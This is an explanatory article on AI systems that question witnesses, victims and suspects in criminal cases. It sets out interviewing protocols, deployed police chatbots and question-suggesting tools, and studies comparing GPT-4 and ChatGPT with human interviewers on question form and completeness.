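# AI Agents That Question People in Criminal Cases: Reliability and Safeguards

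## What questioning in a criminal case is meant to achieve

Investigative interviewing is the questioning of witnesses, victims and suspects to obtain an accurate and complete account of what happened. Police officers do most of it, and the answers affect whom they arrest, what charges follow and what a court hears. Police forces and courts have begun to give parts of this work to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to respond in text and often speech. A model may question the person directly, suggest questions to an officer, or draft the statement afterwards. How well it does these tasks depends on what the questioning is for. Psychologists and lawyers had worked out a good deal about that before language models existed.

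### Who asks, and what comes of it

The first person to question a witness is usually the officer who arrives at the scene or a call handler on the phone. They take an initial account, a brief version of events. The College of Policing's *Introduction to initial accounts* (2020), which guides police in England and Wales, limits this account to what officers need for immediate action: protecting people and property, identifying offenders, securing evidence, establishing whether there was an offence, and judging who is still at risk. If it emerges that the witness may be a suspect, the officer has to stop and give a caution.

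Officers leave detailed questions for the full witness interview, which they plan in advance and ideally hold soon afterwards in a quiet place. The interview normally produces a witness statement, a written account that the witness signs. For children and other vulnerable or intimidated witnesses, it may instead produce a video recording, which the court can play in place of the witness's opening testimony.

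Suspect interviews follow different legal rules from witness interviews. In England and Wales, the officer first cautions the suspect, who may stay silent but risks harming their defence if they later rely in court on something they did not mention. The suspect is entitled to free legal advice, and a solicitor may interrupt to object to unclear or oppressive questions. The main product of the interview is a recording. According to the College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013), the aim is the same as for a witness, to obtain an accurate and reliable account. That account may include a confession, or a denial with an alibi the police can check.

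In court, advocates ask the questions. The side that called the witness goes first and generally may not lead. The other side then cross-examines, and there leading questions are an ordinary tool. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, point out that a defence barrister's role includes looking for inaccuracies and inconsistencies in the prosecution evidence and putting them to the witness. So cross-examination tests an account that already exists, and its product is testimony for magistrates or a jury to weigh. (In much of continental Europe the judge does a large share of this questioning.)

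### Why the form of a question matters

Suppose a man hits someone outside a pub, and a bystander tells an officer, "A man came out and hit him." The officer could continue the questioning in several ways.

| Type | Example | Where the detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Tell me everything that happened outside the pub." | The witness's memory, in whatever order it comes |
| Directive | "What was the man wearing?" | The witness's memory, within a category the officer chose |
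| Option-posing | "Did he have anything in his hand?" | The officer raises the matter; the witness confirms or denies it |
| Suggestive | "He had a bottle in his hand, didn't he?" | The officer supplies both the bottle and the wanted answer |

If the witness says yes to the last question, nobody can tell afterwards whether they remember seeing a bottle on the pavement or got the idea from the officer. The taxonomy comes from research on interviewing children, which Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) reviewed in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*. Answers to open prompts are more likely to be accurate. Their explanation is that an open question makes a person recall, while a narrower one often asks them only to recognise an option. In real interviews, answers to open prompts are also three to five times more informative per prompt. Accuracy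 is harder to establish outside the laboratory because interviewers seldom know what really happened, but the field studies that managed to check it agree with the experiments.

For adults, the College of Policing's *Witnesses' own words and open questioning* (2020) draws on ten laboratory studies with broadly the same result, and rates the evidence as moderate. Narrow questions can produce wrong answers. For example, a witness asked whether a car was dark blue or light blue may pick one even though the car was medium blue. The UK government's *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2022), the official guidance on interviewing witnesses, also describes how a witness who is asked a run of closed questions at the start learns to give short answers, and keeps giving them when the interviewer later wants long ones.

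Suggestive questions can also change what the witness remembers. Memory is reconstructive, as the interviewing researchers Milne and May explained in a 2026 article, and people absorb details they meet after the event. The College of Policing's *Non-leading approach to questioning* (2020) summarises twenty studies of misleading questions, which on balance indicate that such questions can lead witnesses to report things they never saw. Asking about "the gun" produces more errors than asking about "a gun", because "the" presupposes that there was one.

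A question's type depends on what the witness has already said. "Where did the bottle hit him?" is directive if the witness has mentioned seeing a bottle hit the man, and suggestive if not. Anyone classifying questions, or choosing the next one, therefore has to keep track of everything the witness has said. British guidance uses different categories, "specific-closed", "forced-choice" and "leading", which correspond only loosely to these types. A specific-closed question may raise a subject the witness has not mentioned, while a directive question, as Lamb and colleagues use the term, stays with what the witness has already brought up.

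### From interrogation to interview protocols

For much of the twentieth century, police in many countries used accusatory questioning, in which the officer started out believing the suspect was guilty and worked towards a confession. Milne and May note that this raises the risk of false confessions. Britain turned away from this approach after a series of miscarriages of justice and close study of how officers questioned suspects. *Video Taping Police Interviews with Suspects* (Baldwin, 1992) examined 400 video and 200 audio recordings from 1989 and 1990. Milne and May take it to show that officers routinely sought confirmation of what they already assumed. Baldwin also found that some officers had great difficulty with even the simplest cases and often did not know it. *Police Interview Techniques* (Baldwin, 1993) described many interviews as feeble, conducted by nervous officers who knew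 that a confession would be a convenient shortcut.

In 1992 a team of police practitioners and academics produced PEACE, an interview model named after its phases, and British police dropped the word "interrogation". In planning and preparation, the officer reviews the evidence and writes down what the interview has to cover. In engage and explain, the officer builds rapport and tells the person why they are there and what will happen. The account phase ("account, clarification and challenge") opens with something like "tell me what happened". The officer then splits the answer into topics, probes each one, and only afterwards takes up inconsistencies. At closure, the officer summarises the account and lets the person correct it. Evaluation, after the interview, covers the information and the interviewer's own performance. Similar models include PRICE in Scotland and KREATIV in Norway (Farrugia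 et al., 2024). In a recent set of European police surveys by Schell Leugers et al. (2026), most officers endorsed this kind of rapport-based questioning, although what officers endorse in a survey may differ from what they do in interviews.

PEACE does not specify how to help a willing witness remember more. For that, British police adopted the cognitive interview, which psychologists had introduced in 1984. The original version asks witnesses to do four things: report everything, however trivial; put themselves mentally back in the scene; go through the events in a different order; and describe them from another perspective. A later version, the enhanced cognitive interview, adds techniques for handing control to the witness, who has the information. *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* reports experiments from the 1980s in which experienced police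 personnel interviewed people 48 hours after they had watched films of simulated violent crimes. The cognitive interview drew out significantly more correct information than a standard police interview, with no difference in the amount of incorrect information. It also made witnesses less susceptible to misleading questions, though it requires a cooperative witness.

Children need more protection from suggestion, especially those aged six and under. Lamb and colleagues at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) developed the NICHD protocol for interviewing them. The interviewer begins with ground rules (it is fine to answer "I don't know", or to correct the interviewer), builds rapport, and has the child practise by describing a recent neutral event in detail. The interviewer then turns to the investigation, using prompts that are as open as possible. If the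 child makes an allegation, the next prompt is "Tell me everything", followed by invitations that reuse the child's own words, such as "You mentioned a car. Tell me more about that." The interviewer asks directive questions only once the child's free recall is exhausted, and option-posing questions only if something essential is still missing. A revised version, the subject of *Examining reluctance and emotional support in forensic interviews with child victims* (2019), adds emotional support for children who are reluctant to talk.

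In field studies in four countries, interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as those who did not, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive questions. Roughly a quarter of the details still came from those riskier questions.

### From the statement to the trial

For every offence, the prosecution must establish certain facts, which police call the points to prove. For the assault outside the pub, these include that this man used force on the other, that he did so intentionally or recklessly, and that he was not acting in lawful self-defence. The College of Policing tells officers to include these points and any likely defences in the interview plan, and to consider them again when preparing the statement.

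Investigators who want to cover every point can be tempted to prompt people into describing something they did not see, hear or do. The Post Office warned investigators not to do this in *A guide to interviewing*, which later became an exhibit in the public inquiry into its wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters.

Witnesses' answers reach the people who decide whether to charge through a written statement, which is on form MG11 in England and Wales. The police make the charging decision for less serious offences, and the Crown Prosecution Service makes it for more serious ones. Prosecutors first consider whether the evidence they could use in court is reliable and strong enough to make a conviction realistic, and then whether the public interest favours prosecuting. Because they work largely from documents, an addition to the statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge,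 as Calder and colleagues warn, and an omission can make a strong case look too weak.

After charge, the prosecution must disclose relevant material to the defence, including material it does not rely on, if that material is likely to undermine the prosecution or assist the defence. Officers must therefore keep their interview notes. Defence lawyers read the evidence against their client and advise on the plea. If the defendant pleads guilty, the case goes to sentencing, usually without anyone cross-examining the witnesses. If not, there is a trial. In the magistrates' court, where over 90% of criminal cases end, magistrates or a district judge decide both law and fact. In the Crown Court, a judge rules on the law and a jury decides the facts.

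### Two standards for an interviewer

Training a language model means adjusting it until it predicts well how a piece of text continues, which is a very general skill. In use, the model receives a prompt, which may contain instructions, facts about the case and the conversation so far, and it generates a reply piece by piece. A developer can write "ask open questions first" into the prompt, or paste in a whole interview protocol. This makes the wanted behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. The model may also hallucinate, which means producing content with no basis in what it was given.

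Questioning itself can fall short in procedural fidelity or in completeness. Procedural fidelity is the degree to which an interview contains the required steps in the required order and form. Completeness is the share of the matters required by the case that were both raised in questioning and preserved in the record. An officer could take the witness from outside the pub through every phase of the interview, using only good open questions, and never find out whether the other man swung first. Fidelity would be high, but the self-defence point would be missing. A list of forty yes/no questions might cover every point to prove but produce an account that a defence barrister could easily discredit.

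The two standards also conflict in practice, because witnesses recalling freely report what seems important to them, which may not cover the points that must be proved in law. Under the protocols, interviewers take the witness's own account first and then ask about the gaps, which works only if they notice them. Neither standard guarantees truth, since a witness can be honestly mistaken even in a perfect interview.

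### How well trained people do

Any comparison of a machine with the guidance should take into account that human interviewers often don't follow it either. Lamb and colleagues reviewed studies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Sweden, Finland and Israel, and found that people who interview children use open prompts quite rarely. This was true even of interviewers who had extensive training, knew the recommendations and often believed they were following them. The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Question Types in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2025), a research bibliography, includes a study in which interviewers typically gave a single open invitation before moving to narrower prompts, even though nearly 70% of the main invitations had produced relevant information.

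Police questions to adult witnesses are somewhat better in form. *The art of inquiring* (2025) assessed 103 real eyewitness interviews by Dutch police and rated 69% of the questions appropriate. Most of the rest were closed questions and suggestive ones were rare, so fidelity was reasonable. But there was a serious gap in completeness, because the officers missed 84% of their opportunities to ask about factors that can impair an eyewitness's accuracy.

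In England and Wales, a national evaluation in 2001 found suspect interviews adequate and witness interviews poor. Milne, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive interview*, attribute this partly to a habit of "taking a statement" instead of conducting an interview, and partly to a lack of any supervision of witness interviews. Although they have no count, they suspect that poor witness interviewing has caused at least as many miscarriages of justice as coerced confessions, if cases where guilty people were never charged are included. *A survey of US police on-the-scene and station witness interviews*, which covered 392 officers from 36 states, also found little training specific to witnesses and a disproportionate focus on suspects.

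More training can only partly improve questioning. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) cite a study of simulated practice interviews in which only 32% to 43% of trained participants reliably changed how they questioned, and they note that gains can fade quickly once feedback stops. Interviewers also tire, lose concentration and forget the background to the case, while having to listen, remember what the witness has said and compose the next question. Sun and colleagues consider this load a plausible cause of bad questions, but acknowledge that few researchers have measured the size of its effect.

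## How a questioning agent works and where such systems are used

A questioning agent is a system built on a language model that asks a person questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. It must listen, remember and compose the next question, the same tasks that overload a human interviewer, but the software does them as separate steps. An error in one step passes into the next, and there may be nobody monitoring the interview who would notice it.

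### One turn of the conversation

Companies that sell these systems to police publish little about how they work. The steps below are typical of a voice system that works from a checklist, and several real systems described later use some of them. Suppose the bystander from outside the pub tells an agent over the phone, "He hit him. The other one had been shoving him, though. I didn't see a bottle."

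Speech recognition software first turns the witness's speech into text. It also has to judge when the witness has finished, usually by waiting for a silence. But a witness who is trying to remember something may be silent for a while, and an agent that speaks too soon interrupts the recall it is supposed to encourage. Small recognition errors can also matter a lot. If the witness says "I didn't see a bottle" and the software transcribes it as "I did see a bottle", the agent may continue with "Tell me more about the bottle." This is suggestive, but it looks like good practice in the transcript because it seems to pick up the witness's own word.

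The software then assembles the prompt from the instructions, the case material and the dialogue so far. The model has no other memory of the interview. In a long conversation, the developer may save space by replacing the early answers with a summary, which can drop or distort details. Case material is harder to handle. If the prompt includes another witness's statement about a bottle, the model may work the bottle into a question, but without that statement the agent cannot detect that the two accounts conflict. Under PEACE, human interviewers leave inconsistencies until after the free account. A developer could follow the same order by adding the case material to the prompt only after the free account.

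Next, the model updates a list of matters still to be covered, such as the points to prove for an assault. The shoving is relevant to self-defence, and a model might tick that point off because the witness mentioned the shoving, even though nobody has asked whether it had stopped before the blow. If the police left something off the list, the agent will probably never ask about it unless the witness brings it up.

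Now the model produces a question. Some systems pick from approved templates and others let the model write freely. Templates rule out some bad wording but cope poorly with unexpected answers. Milne and May divide the errors of language models in police work into three kinds, and all of them can occur here:

- A factual error is an untrue statement, such as telling the witness that the law obliges them to answer.
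- A faithfulness error departs from the material the model received. "How many times did he kick him?" would be one, because the witness mentioned no kick.
- A task-specific error gets the facts right and still fails at the job. "How hard did he hit him, and how close were you?" asks two things at once.

A check may reject a question before the witness hears it. A fixed rule can catch "didn't he?" at the end of a sentence. Catching a question that introduces a new detail requires comparing it with everything the witness has said, so developers would normally use a language model for that. If the same model wrote the question, it may overlook the new detail again when checking. Even a perfect check of this kind would not catch a misheard word, as with the bottle, because it works from the transcript.

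Finally, a rule determines whether the agent continues, stops or calls a human. An agent that stops as soon as the list is empty may cut off a witness who has more to say, while one that always continues until then may keep pressing someone who doesn't know the answers. Recognising when to call a human is fairly easy if a caller says "my husband hits me", but much harder if a witness gradually reveals their own part in a fight. At that point, an officer would have to stop and give a caution.

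### Four roles

Few police systems do all of this. They differ in how much of the interview the machine decides.

| Role | Who chooses the next question | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning agent | The machine | What to ask, how to phrase it and when to stop |
| Question suggester | A human, who sees the machine's proposals | Which gaps and contradictions to point out |
| Recorder | A human | Which words the speakers used |
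| Statement drafter | A human | Which answers go into the statement, and in what wording |

One product can fill several roles. The systems below appear under the role that gives them the most influence over the questions.

### Systems that ask the questions themselves

In July 2025, TRULEO, a US company that sells AI software to police departments, announced two agents that question witnesses. With the first, an officer at a scene such as a car accident directs witnesses to a phone line, where the system asks them questions and produces a structured statement. With the second, an alternative to knocking on doors, police give out a phone number within a chosen area, and residents call or text it anonymously. The system interviews them, filters their answers and highlights the leads it rates as most promising.

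TRULEO claims that its interviews are free of the effects of fatigue and unconscious bias. Software doesn't get tired, but language models can pick up biases from the text they learn from, and the company offered no data on bias. It also didn't mention any interview protocol or explain how witnesses would check and correct their statements. The one investigation it cited, into a ten-year-old disappearance in Iowa, used a different feature, which summarises case files. The anonymous line is limited as a source of evidence because police can't ask a caller they can't identify to sign a statement or testify. It can produce leads, although detectives may overlook an answer that the filter ranks low.

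A month later, the Kershaw County Sheriff's Office became the first sheriff's agency in South Carolina to adopt the company's investigative software, which includes remote, anonymous witness interviews. The local radio station Kool 102.7 reported this in *Kershaw County Sheriff's Office Becomes First in South Carolina to Deploy AI-Powered* (2025), which reads like a press release, quotes the company's chief executive and doesn't give the number of interviews. There seems to be no independent reporting on how any of these interviews went, so the adoption shows only that deputies had access to the tool. Buyers may struggle to find out more, because each of more than 18,000 US law enforcement agencies makes its own decision about AI without the expertise or resources to assess the products, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

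Other systems question people who want to report a crime. Since October 2025, visitors to police division headquarters in Singapore have been able to use a self-help kiosk with a chatbot that takes them through a step-by-step conversation and drafts a report for them to review (Singapore Police Force, *R-COP*, 2025). Similar pilots followed in the second half of 2026. In California, the Citrus Heights police launched OneReport, an interactive service for reporting non-emergency crimes, suspicious activity and tips (Williams, *Citrus Heights Police launch AI-powered non-emergency crime reporting portal*, 2026, based on the department's press release). In England, Cambridgeshire residents can now report some non-emergency crimes through an AI conversation (Elworthy, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*, 2026). Cambridgeshire is one of several forces piloting the system,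 Citizen Assist.

These services are somewhere between a web form and an interview, but a victim's answers may be the first account anyone records. A defence lawyer can later compare that account with the signed statement. If the agent's questions introduced a detail into the first account, the two documents may agree on that detail only because the agent suggested it.

Bobbi, the best-documented police assistant in Britain, answers common non-emergency questions. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched it in November 2025, and it uses only information that the two forces supplied. At launch it could not take crime reports, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). Bobbi holds conversations on its own, but it is not a questioning agent in the full sense because it does not try to obtain a person's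 account. Six months after launch, its supplier, Salesforce, wrote that Bobbi could not "yet" file a report, and the forces said they were working to expand what it can do.

Bobbi's last step, according to Salesforce, is to hand the conversation over to a human. When Bobbi detects a high-risk word or phrase, such as one about stalking or sexual assault, it alerts a human supervisor in the background and offers the person a live chat with a member of staff, who receives the full transcript and a generated summary. Salesforce reports that Bobbi has identified at least one serious offence every day since launch. It does not report how many Bobbi missed, and judging the handover rule requires both numbers.

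The published figures on Bobbi's workload are hard to reconcile. In July 2026 the forces counted about 200 conversations a day and said around 45% needed no staff intervention, according to Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026). In October, Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) reported more than 10,000 interactions since launch, with over 75% resolved without a human. At 200 a day, Bobbi would have passed 10,000 in less than two months. The two sets of figures may count different things. "Resolved" seems to mean that no member of staff stepped in, so the percentage doesn't show whether people got correct answers.

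More such systems are planned, largely because police receive so many calls that are not about crimes. *UK police to use chatbots as first line in crime fighting* (The National, 2026), which covers a government plan from January 2026, reports that London's Metropolitan Police found only 15% of its 999 calls were genuine emergencies. *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, August 2026) describes a system that will redirect callers to the right agency. Police in Boulder, Colorado, plan to have an AI agent called Ashley answer their non-emergency line (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). These systems mostly determine who will question the caller, but they can still do harm if they send a victim to the wrong place.

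### Systems that suggest questions

Chinese researchers have published the most detailed designs for question suggesters. *Research and Exploration of an Intelligent Interrogation Transcription System for Public Security* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Nanjing Police University that uses speech recognition to transcribe an interrogation as it happens. A language model such as DeepSeek, further trained on legal documents and past transcripts, extracts seven elements (who, what, when, where, why, how and with whom) and enters them in a template for that type of case. When the model detects a missing element or a gap in the timeline, it suggests a follow-up question to the officer, such as where the suspect was at a certain time. Other components compare statements across documents and flag contradictions.

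The questioning agent supplies a list of open matters so that the questioning is complete, and an officer asks the questions. The system also checks for procedural gaps, such as a missing notice of rights or a missing signature, but it isn't designed to tell an officer that a question was leading. By contrast, Milne and May have proposed live prompts that would help an interviewer ask open, non-leading questions, though they say the idea still needs research.

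The Nanjing system could hide an officer's failure to notify suspects of their rights, a risk its developers take too lightly. When the officer types a short note that the suspect was "informed of their rights and obligations", the system expands it into the complete notification, so the transcript contains the full wording whether or not the officer spoke it. The procedural check scans this draft transcript, so it could find the notice present and raise no alert. A check against the audio recording would not have this weakness.

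Zhou and colleagues claim that the system cuts transcription time by more than half and makes transcripts more complete, but they describe no experiment to support either claim. They acknowledge that hallucinations still cause factual errors. They also name two systems already in use, one in the city of Liuzhou and a commercial product called Lujing Zhixun. Both recommend follow-up questions and draft transcripts, and Zhou and colleagues say they reduce the time needed by about 30%.

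A patent application from a company in Xiamen applies the same idea to smuggling cases. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Method, device, electronic equipment and storage medium for assisting intelligent interrogation*, work from the written record of an interrogation, which their system processes as follows:

1. It corrects apparent typing errors and keeps a list of where they were.
2. It extracts the times, places, people, goods and sums of money.
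3. It compares these with a preset list of what a smuggling case needs, including the suspect's intent, and lists what is missing.
4. For each gap it retrieves a questioning strategy with example questions.
5. It looks for contradictions, using rules about times, quantities, tax rates and transport routes, and proposes questions about them.

The interrogators then question the suspect again and feed in the updated record, and the cycle repeats. The system finally grades the record's quality.

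The first step could wrongly change an unusual name or a suspect's odd turn of phrase, because one version of the method treats rare combinations of characters as errors. A person can check for such mistakes by reading the list of corrections. The patent application, filed in December 2025, describes existing AI tools for interrogation as insufficiently accurate and reliable. It is not evidence that any customs or police service uses the method.

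Judges can receive suggestions too. In June 2024, the courts in Shenzhen introduced an AI system that records what both parties say at a hearing, analyses it in real time and flags ambiguities. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told the news agency Xinhua that the system had prompted her to ask more pointed questions. In one case it picked out inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which she then raised at the hearing. *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, which includes her account, says the system is used in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases but does not mention criminal cases. Its results concern speed, such as a 31% rise in concluded civil and commercial cases, so they don't show how often the prompts were right or whether judges came to rely on them.

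*China*, a University of Oxford survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, describes a different tool for criminal trials, the 206 System. Shanghai's High People's Court developed it with the technology company iFlyTek. The system analyses the facts of a case and checks that the file contains each required piece of evidence, but the survey does not describe it as proposing questions. As of August 2025, China had no legislation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings.

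### Systems that record or draft

In Norway's AI4Interviews, people ask all the questions. Norwegian police conduct more than 150,000 interviews a year, about 45,000 of them away from the station, and officers used to type them up by hand. In the pilot, which began in the Oslo and Western districts in 2025, a patrol officer records a witness with an app. Software sends a copy of the recording for transcription within the police network, and the officer corrects the text and validates it as an official document.

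The Norwegian Police say the language technology is "over 80%" accurate, without defining the measure. If the figure is the share of words that are correct, up to a fifth could be wrong before the officer's review, which would make the review a substantial job. Anyone who doubts a passage can listen to the recording. The project is also testing software that turns dictated notes from crime scenes into standard reports, which moves the project towards drafting.

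Drafting tools go further than transcription because they select and rephrase what was said, but the two described here do not choose what to ask. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* covers a tool piloted by Hertfordshire Constabulary that turns the audio of interviews with domestic abuse victims into MG11 witness statements. San Francisco police are trying out Axon's Draft One, which writes first drafts of police reports from body-camera audio, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026).

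### Whether any machine questions suspects alone

There is no public evidence that any police force lets a machine conduct a formal suspect interview by itself, but police do not publish everything they try, so some may do so without disclosing it. The designs aimed at suspects are Chinese, and all of them leave an officer in charge of the questions.

The closest existing use of such an agent is in covert police work. A US company, Massive Blue, offers police AI personas that exchange messages with suspects by text and on social media. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* drew on a presentation the company gave to the Texas Department of Public Safety, and reported that the product had led to no known arrests as of the previous summer. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reported that a company was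 still offering such personas to departments across the country in August 2026. These exchanges are very different from an interview under caution, because the suspects presumably do not know that they are dealing with the police or a machine.

A questioning agent could also interview a suspect by accident. TRULEO's example of a witness is someone involved in a vehicle accident, but a driver in a crash may be both a witness to the other driver's mistake and a suspect because of their own. If the officer sends that driver to the phone line and the driver admits to having looked at a text message, the agent is then questioning a suspect on its own, unless the admission triggers its stopping rule.

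## Whether the agent follows the interview procedure

An interview procedure may require many steps, such as stopping when a witness turns out to be a suspect. Checking whether a questioning agent takes these steps is easier than checking whether it finds out the truth, because most of the evidence of compliance is in the transcript.

### Scoring fidelity from a transcript

Procedural fidelity has three parts, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

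| Part | What the scorer checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Required steps | Whether each step on the list took place | The agent never tells the witness that "I don't know" is a fine answer |
| Order | Where each step first appears | The agent asks what the man was wearing before it asks for a free account |
| Form | The type of each question, given everything said before it | "Where did the bottle hit him?", when the witness has mentioned no bottle |

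A scorer can report the share of required steps that took place, or pass the interview only if none is missing. An interview with eleven of twelve steps scores 92% on the first measure and fails the second. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict measure for simulated Chinese trials in which a language model plays the judge. A stage of the trial counts as complete only if the model performs every required action correctly. In criminal trials, GPT-4o scored 49.3 out of 100 and Claude 3.7 scored 56.9. Both models are now old, and a language model did the scoring without a reference answer.

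The order of questions is harder to score when the rules are conditional. The NICHD protocol, for instance, allows option-posing questions only as a last resort, so the scorer has to judge whether the child had more to tell.

Checking the form of the questions takes the most work, because a scorer must label every question by type and then calculate the share of recommended ones. Even trained people disagree about the labels. The two coders in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, described below, reached a reliability of 0.76 on 150 practice items. Language models can label questions more cheaply, but their scores also vary. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether the same answers followed the same instructions. Their scores differed by about 7 points on average, although the ranking of the systems barely changed. Comparing two agents under the same scorer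 is therefore safer than requiring an agent to reach a fixed score such as 95%.

### Good questions on paper, worse ones in conversation

*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of question form. Its two experiments with GPT-4 produced nearly opposite results.

One experiment used 100 written excerpts based on interviews in suspected child abuse cases. Each excerpt ended with something the child had said, and GPT-4 and 60 psychologists wrote the next question. GPT-4 wrote invitations (open prompts such as "Tell me more about his friends") 67.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the psychologists. It also wrote fewer option-posing questions (3.7% against 31.4%).

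In the other experiment, interviewers spent up to ten minutes questioning child avatars, animated children whose answers follow patterns found in research on real children. GPT-4 conducted sixteen interviews in Japanese, with an assistant reading its questions aloud. In this experiment, "recommended" questions included directive questions as well as invitations. GPT-4 averaged 8.69 recommended and 17.69 non-recommended questions per interview, while professionals averaged 18.75 and 6.81.

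Both comparisons depend heavily on who the humans were. The psychologists had a background in psychology but no specific training in investigative interviewing. They read the guidance once, could not look at it again while writing, and did about as well as people with no background in psychology. When GPT-4 received the same guidance, only 10.2% of its questions were invitations. That share rose to 67.8% after the researchers rewrote the prompt for it, with less explanation and more direct use of examples. If directive questions and short encouragements such as "Go on" also count as recommended, the psychologists did better than GPT-4 on the same guidance, at about 66% against 57%, but GPT-4 reached 96% with the rewritten prompt.

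The professionals in the avatar experiment, by contrast, were psychologists and police officers who had just practised on avatars and received feedback after each interview. The other groups did much less well:

| Interviewer | Recommended questions | Non-recommended questions | Share recommended | Correct details obtained | Wrong details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.69 | 17.69 | 33% | 1.56 | 0.38 |
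| Students before feedback | 8.13 | 8.75 | 44% | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| Students after feedback | 9.81 | 5.94 | 59% | 2.19 | 1.06 |
| Professionals before feedback | 12.25 | 14.50 | 44% | 3.06 | 2.31 |
| Professionals after feedback | 18.75 | 6.81 | 71% | 5.38 | 0.94 |

GPT-4's questions did not differ significantly from those of professionals who had not yet had feedback, though with sixteen interviews per group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The large gap was between GPT-4 and recently trained people. The low number of wrong details in GPT-4's interviews is probably not a strength, because most of its conversations hardly touched on the suspected abuse and so gave the avatar few chances to get details wrong.

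That also explains much of the reversal. In the excerpts, a human interviewer had already kept the child more or less on the subject, and GPT-4 only had to write one good question. With the avatars, GPT-4 had to keep the conversation on the subject itself. The avatars often said "I don't know" or changed the subject, and GPT-4 went along with them. When one said it loved anime, GPT-4 asked what it had been watching lately, and the two ended up discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. When another said it didn't know, GPT-4 told the avatar it didn't have to talk. GPT-4 also sometimes asked two or three questions at once.

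Järvilehto and colleagues suggest that the cause is how developers train these models. A model trained to be a helpful assistant responds to whatever the user has just brought up, while an interviewer has to return gently to a subject the child is avoiding. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two experiments also differed in prompt, language and scoring. "What kind of anime have you been watching lately?" has the correct form of a directive question, so a scorer who looked only at form would miss the problem.

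In the avatar experiment, software labelled GPT-4's questions while people labelled the human interviewers' questions, which weakens the comparison. When people relabelled a fifth of the questions the software had labelled, they agreed with it 76.5% of the time. The software may have been too strict with GPT-4. For instance, it tended to reject questions that were long because they repeated the child's words, although a well-made paraphrase can help a real child. If every disagreement was a recommended question that the software wrongly rejected, GPT-4's share of recommended questions would be about 56% instead of 33%. That is still well below the recently trained professionals but above both groups without feedback, so only the finding that GPT-4 did worse than the trained professionals would hold either way.

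In the excerpt experiment, an earlier version of GPT-4 labelled all the questions, with about 85% accuracy on a checked sample. The researchers left out suggestive questions because recognising them often takes more context than the question provides. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4 suggested a detail the child hadn't mentioned, which is the most serious error in the form of a question.

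### Why longer instructions did not help

Järvilehto and colleagues found that a much shorter prompt worked better than detailed ones for the avatar interviews. With detailed prompts that included guidelines and protocols, the model asked long, complicated questions with several parts. The shorter prompt told it to ask brief, open questions and never leading ones, to follow up on inconsistencies, and to ask about one detail at a time.

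The short prompt contained no ground rules, rapport phase, practice narrative or closure, so the experiment tested the form of the questions and hardly tested whether GPT-4 followed the procedure's steps or their order. None of the prompts stopped GPT-4 from starting questions with "Could you tell me", a polite phrasing that children often answer with just yes or no.

Newer models can follow longer instructions, but only up to a point. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models each had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. With 80 or more rules, no model produced an essay that followed them all. Interview rules differ from rules about an essay's wording, but a protocol can easily contain dozens of rules once all its exceptions are counted.

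### Interviews with real children

Sun and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 as an interviewer in a study of 78 children aged six to eight. Each child watched a video of up to 90 seconds in which a man and a child played and took photographs. Either ChatGPT or one of 38 university students without interview training then questioned the child online. In the ChatGPT interviews, a researcher typed in the child's answers and read each question aloud, so all the children heard a human voice.

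ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per interview and the students about 23. The share of recommended questions was almost the same, at 29% for ChatGPT and 27% for the students. Both were told to "try to always use open questions", but they rarely did. Of ChatGPT's 435 questions, 63% were closed and only one was fully open. The students asked 27 open questions out of 872. ChatGPT repeated itself less and asked fewer irrelevant questions than the students, but more of its questions were too long.

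The children told ChatGPT an average of 8.5 different correct details and told the students 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Per question, ChatGPT obtained about twice as many (0.90 against 0.46). It also drew fewer false details in total, but not per question. ChatGPT's rate of correct details was higher partly because it tended to stop soon after the first few questions, which naturally bring out the most new information about a short video. In both groups the children reported only about a tenth of what the video contained. How much an agent leaves unasked is a matter of completeness, but here it also affected the fidelity scores, because ChatGPT asked fewer bad questions than the students largely by asking fewer questions of any kind.

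Recommended questions drew out more correct details than other questions, regardless of who wrote them, with averages of 1.58 and 0.97. They also drew out slightly more incorrect details (0.18 against 0.12), presumably because longer answers contain more of both. Errors made up a similar share of the details, roughly 10% for recommended questions and 11% for the others.

These children were cooperative, had seen something harmless and answered straight away. The prompt contained no protocol and no instruction to build rapport, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT would have taken the required steps.

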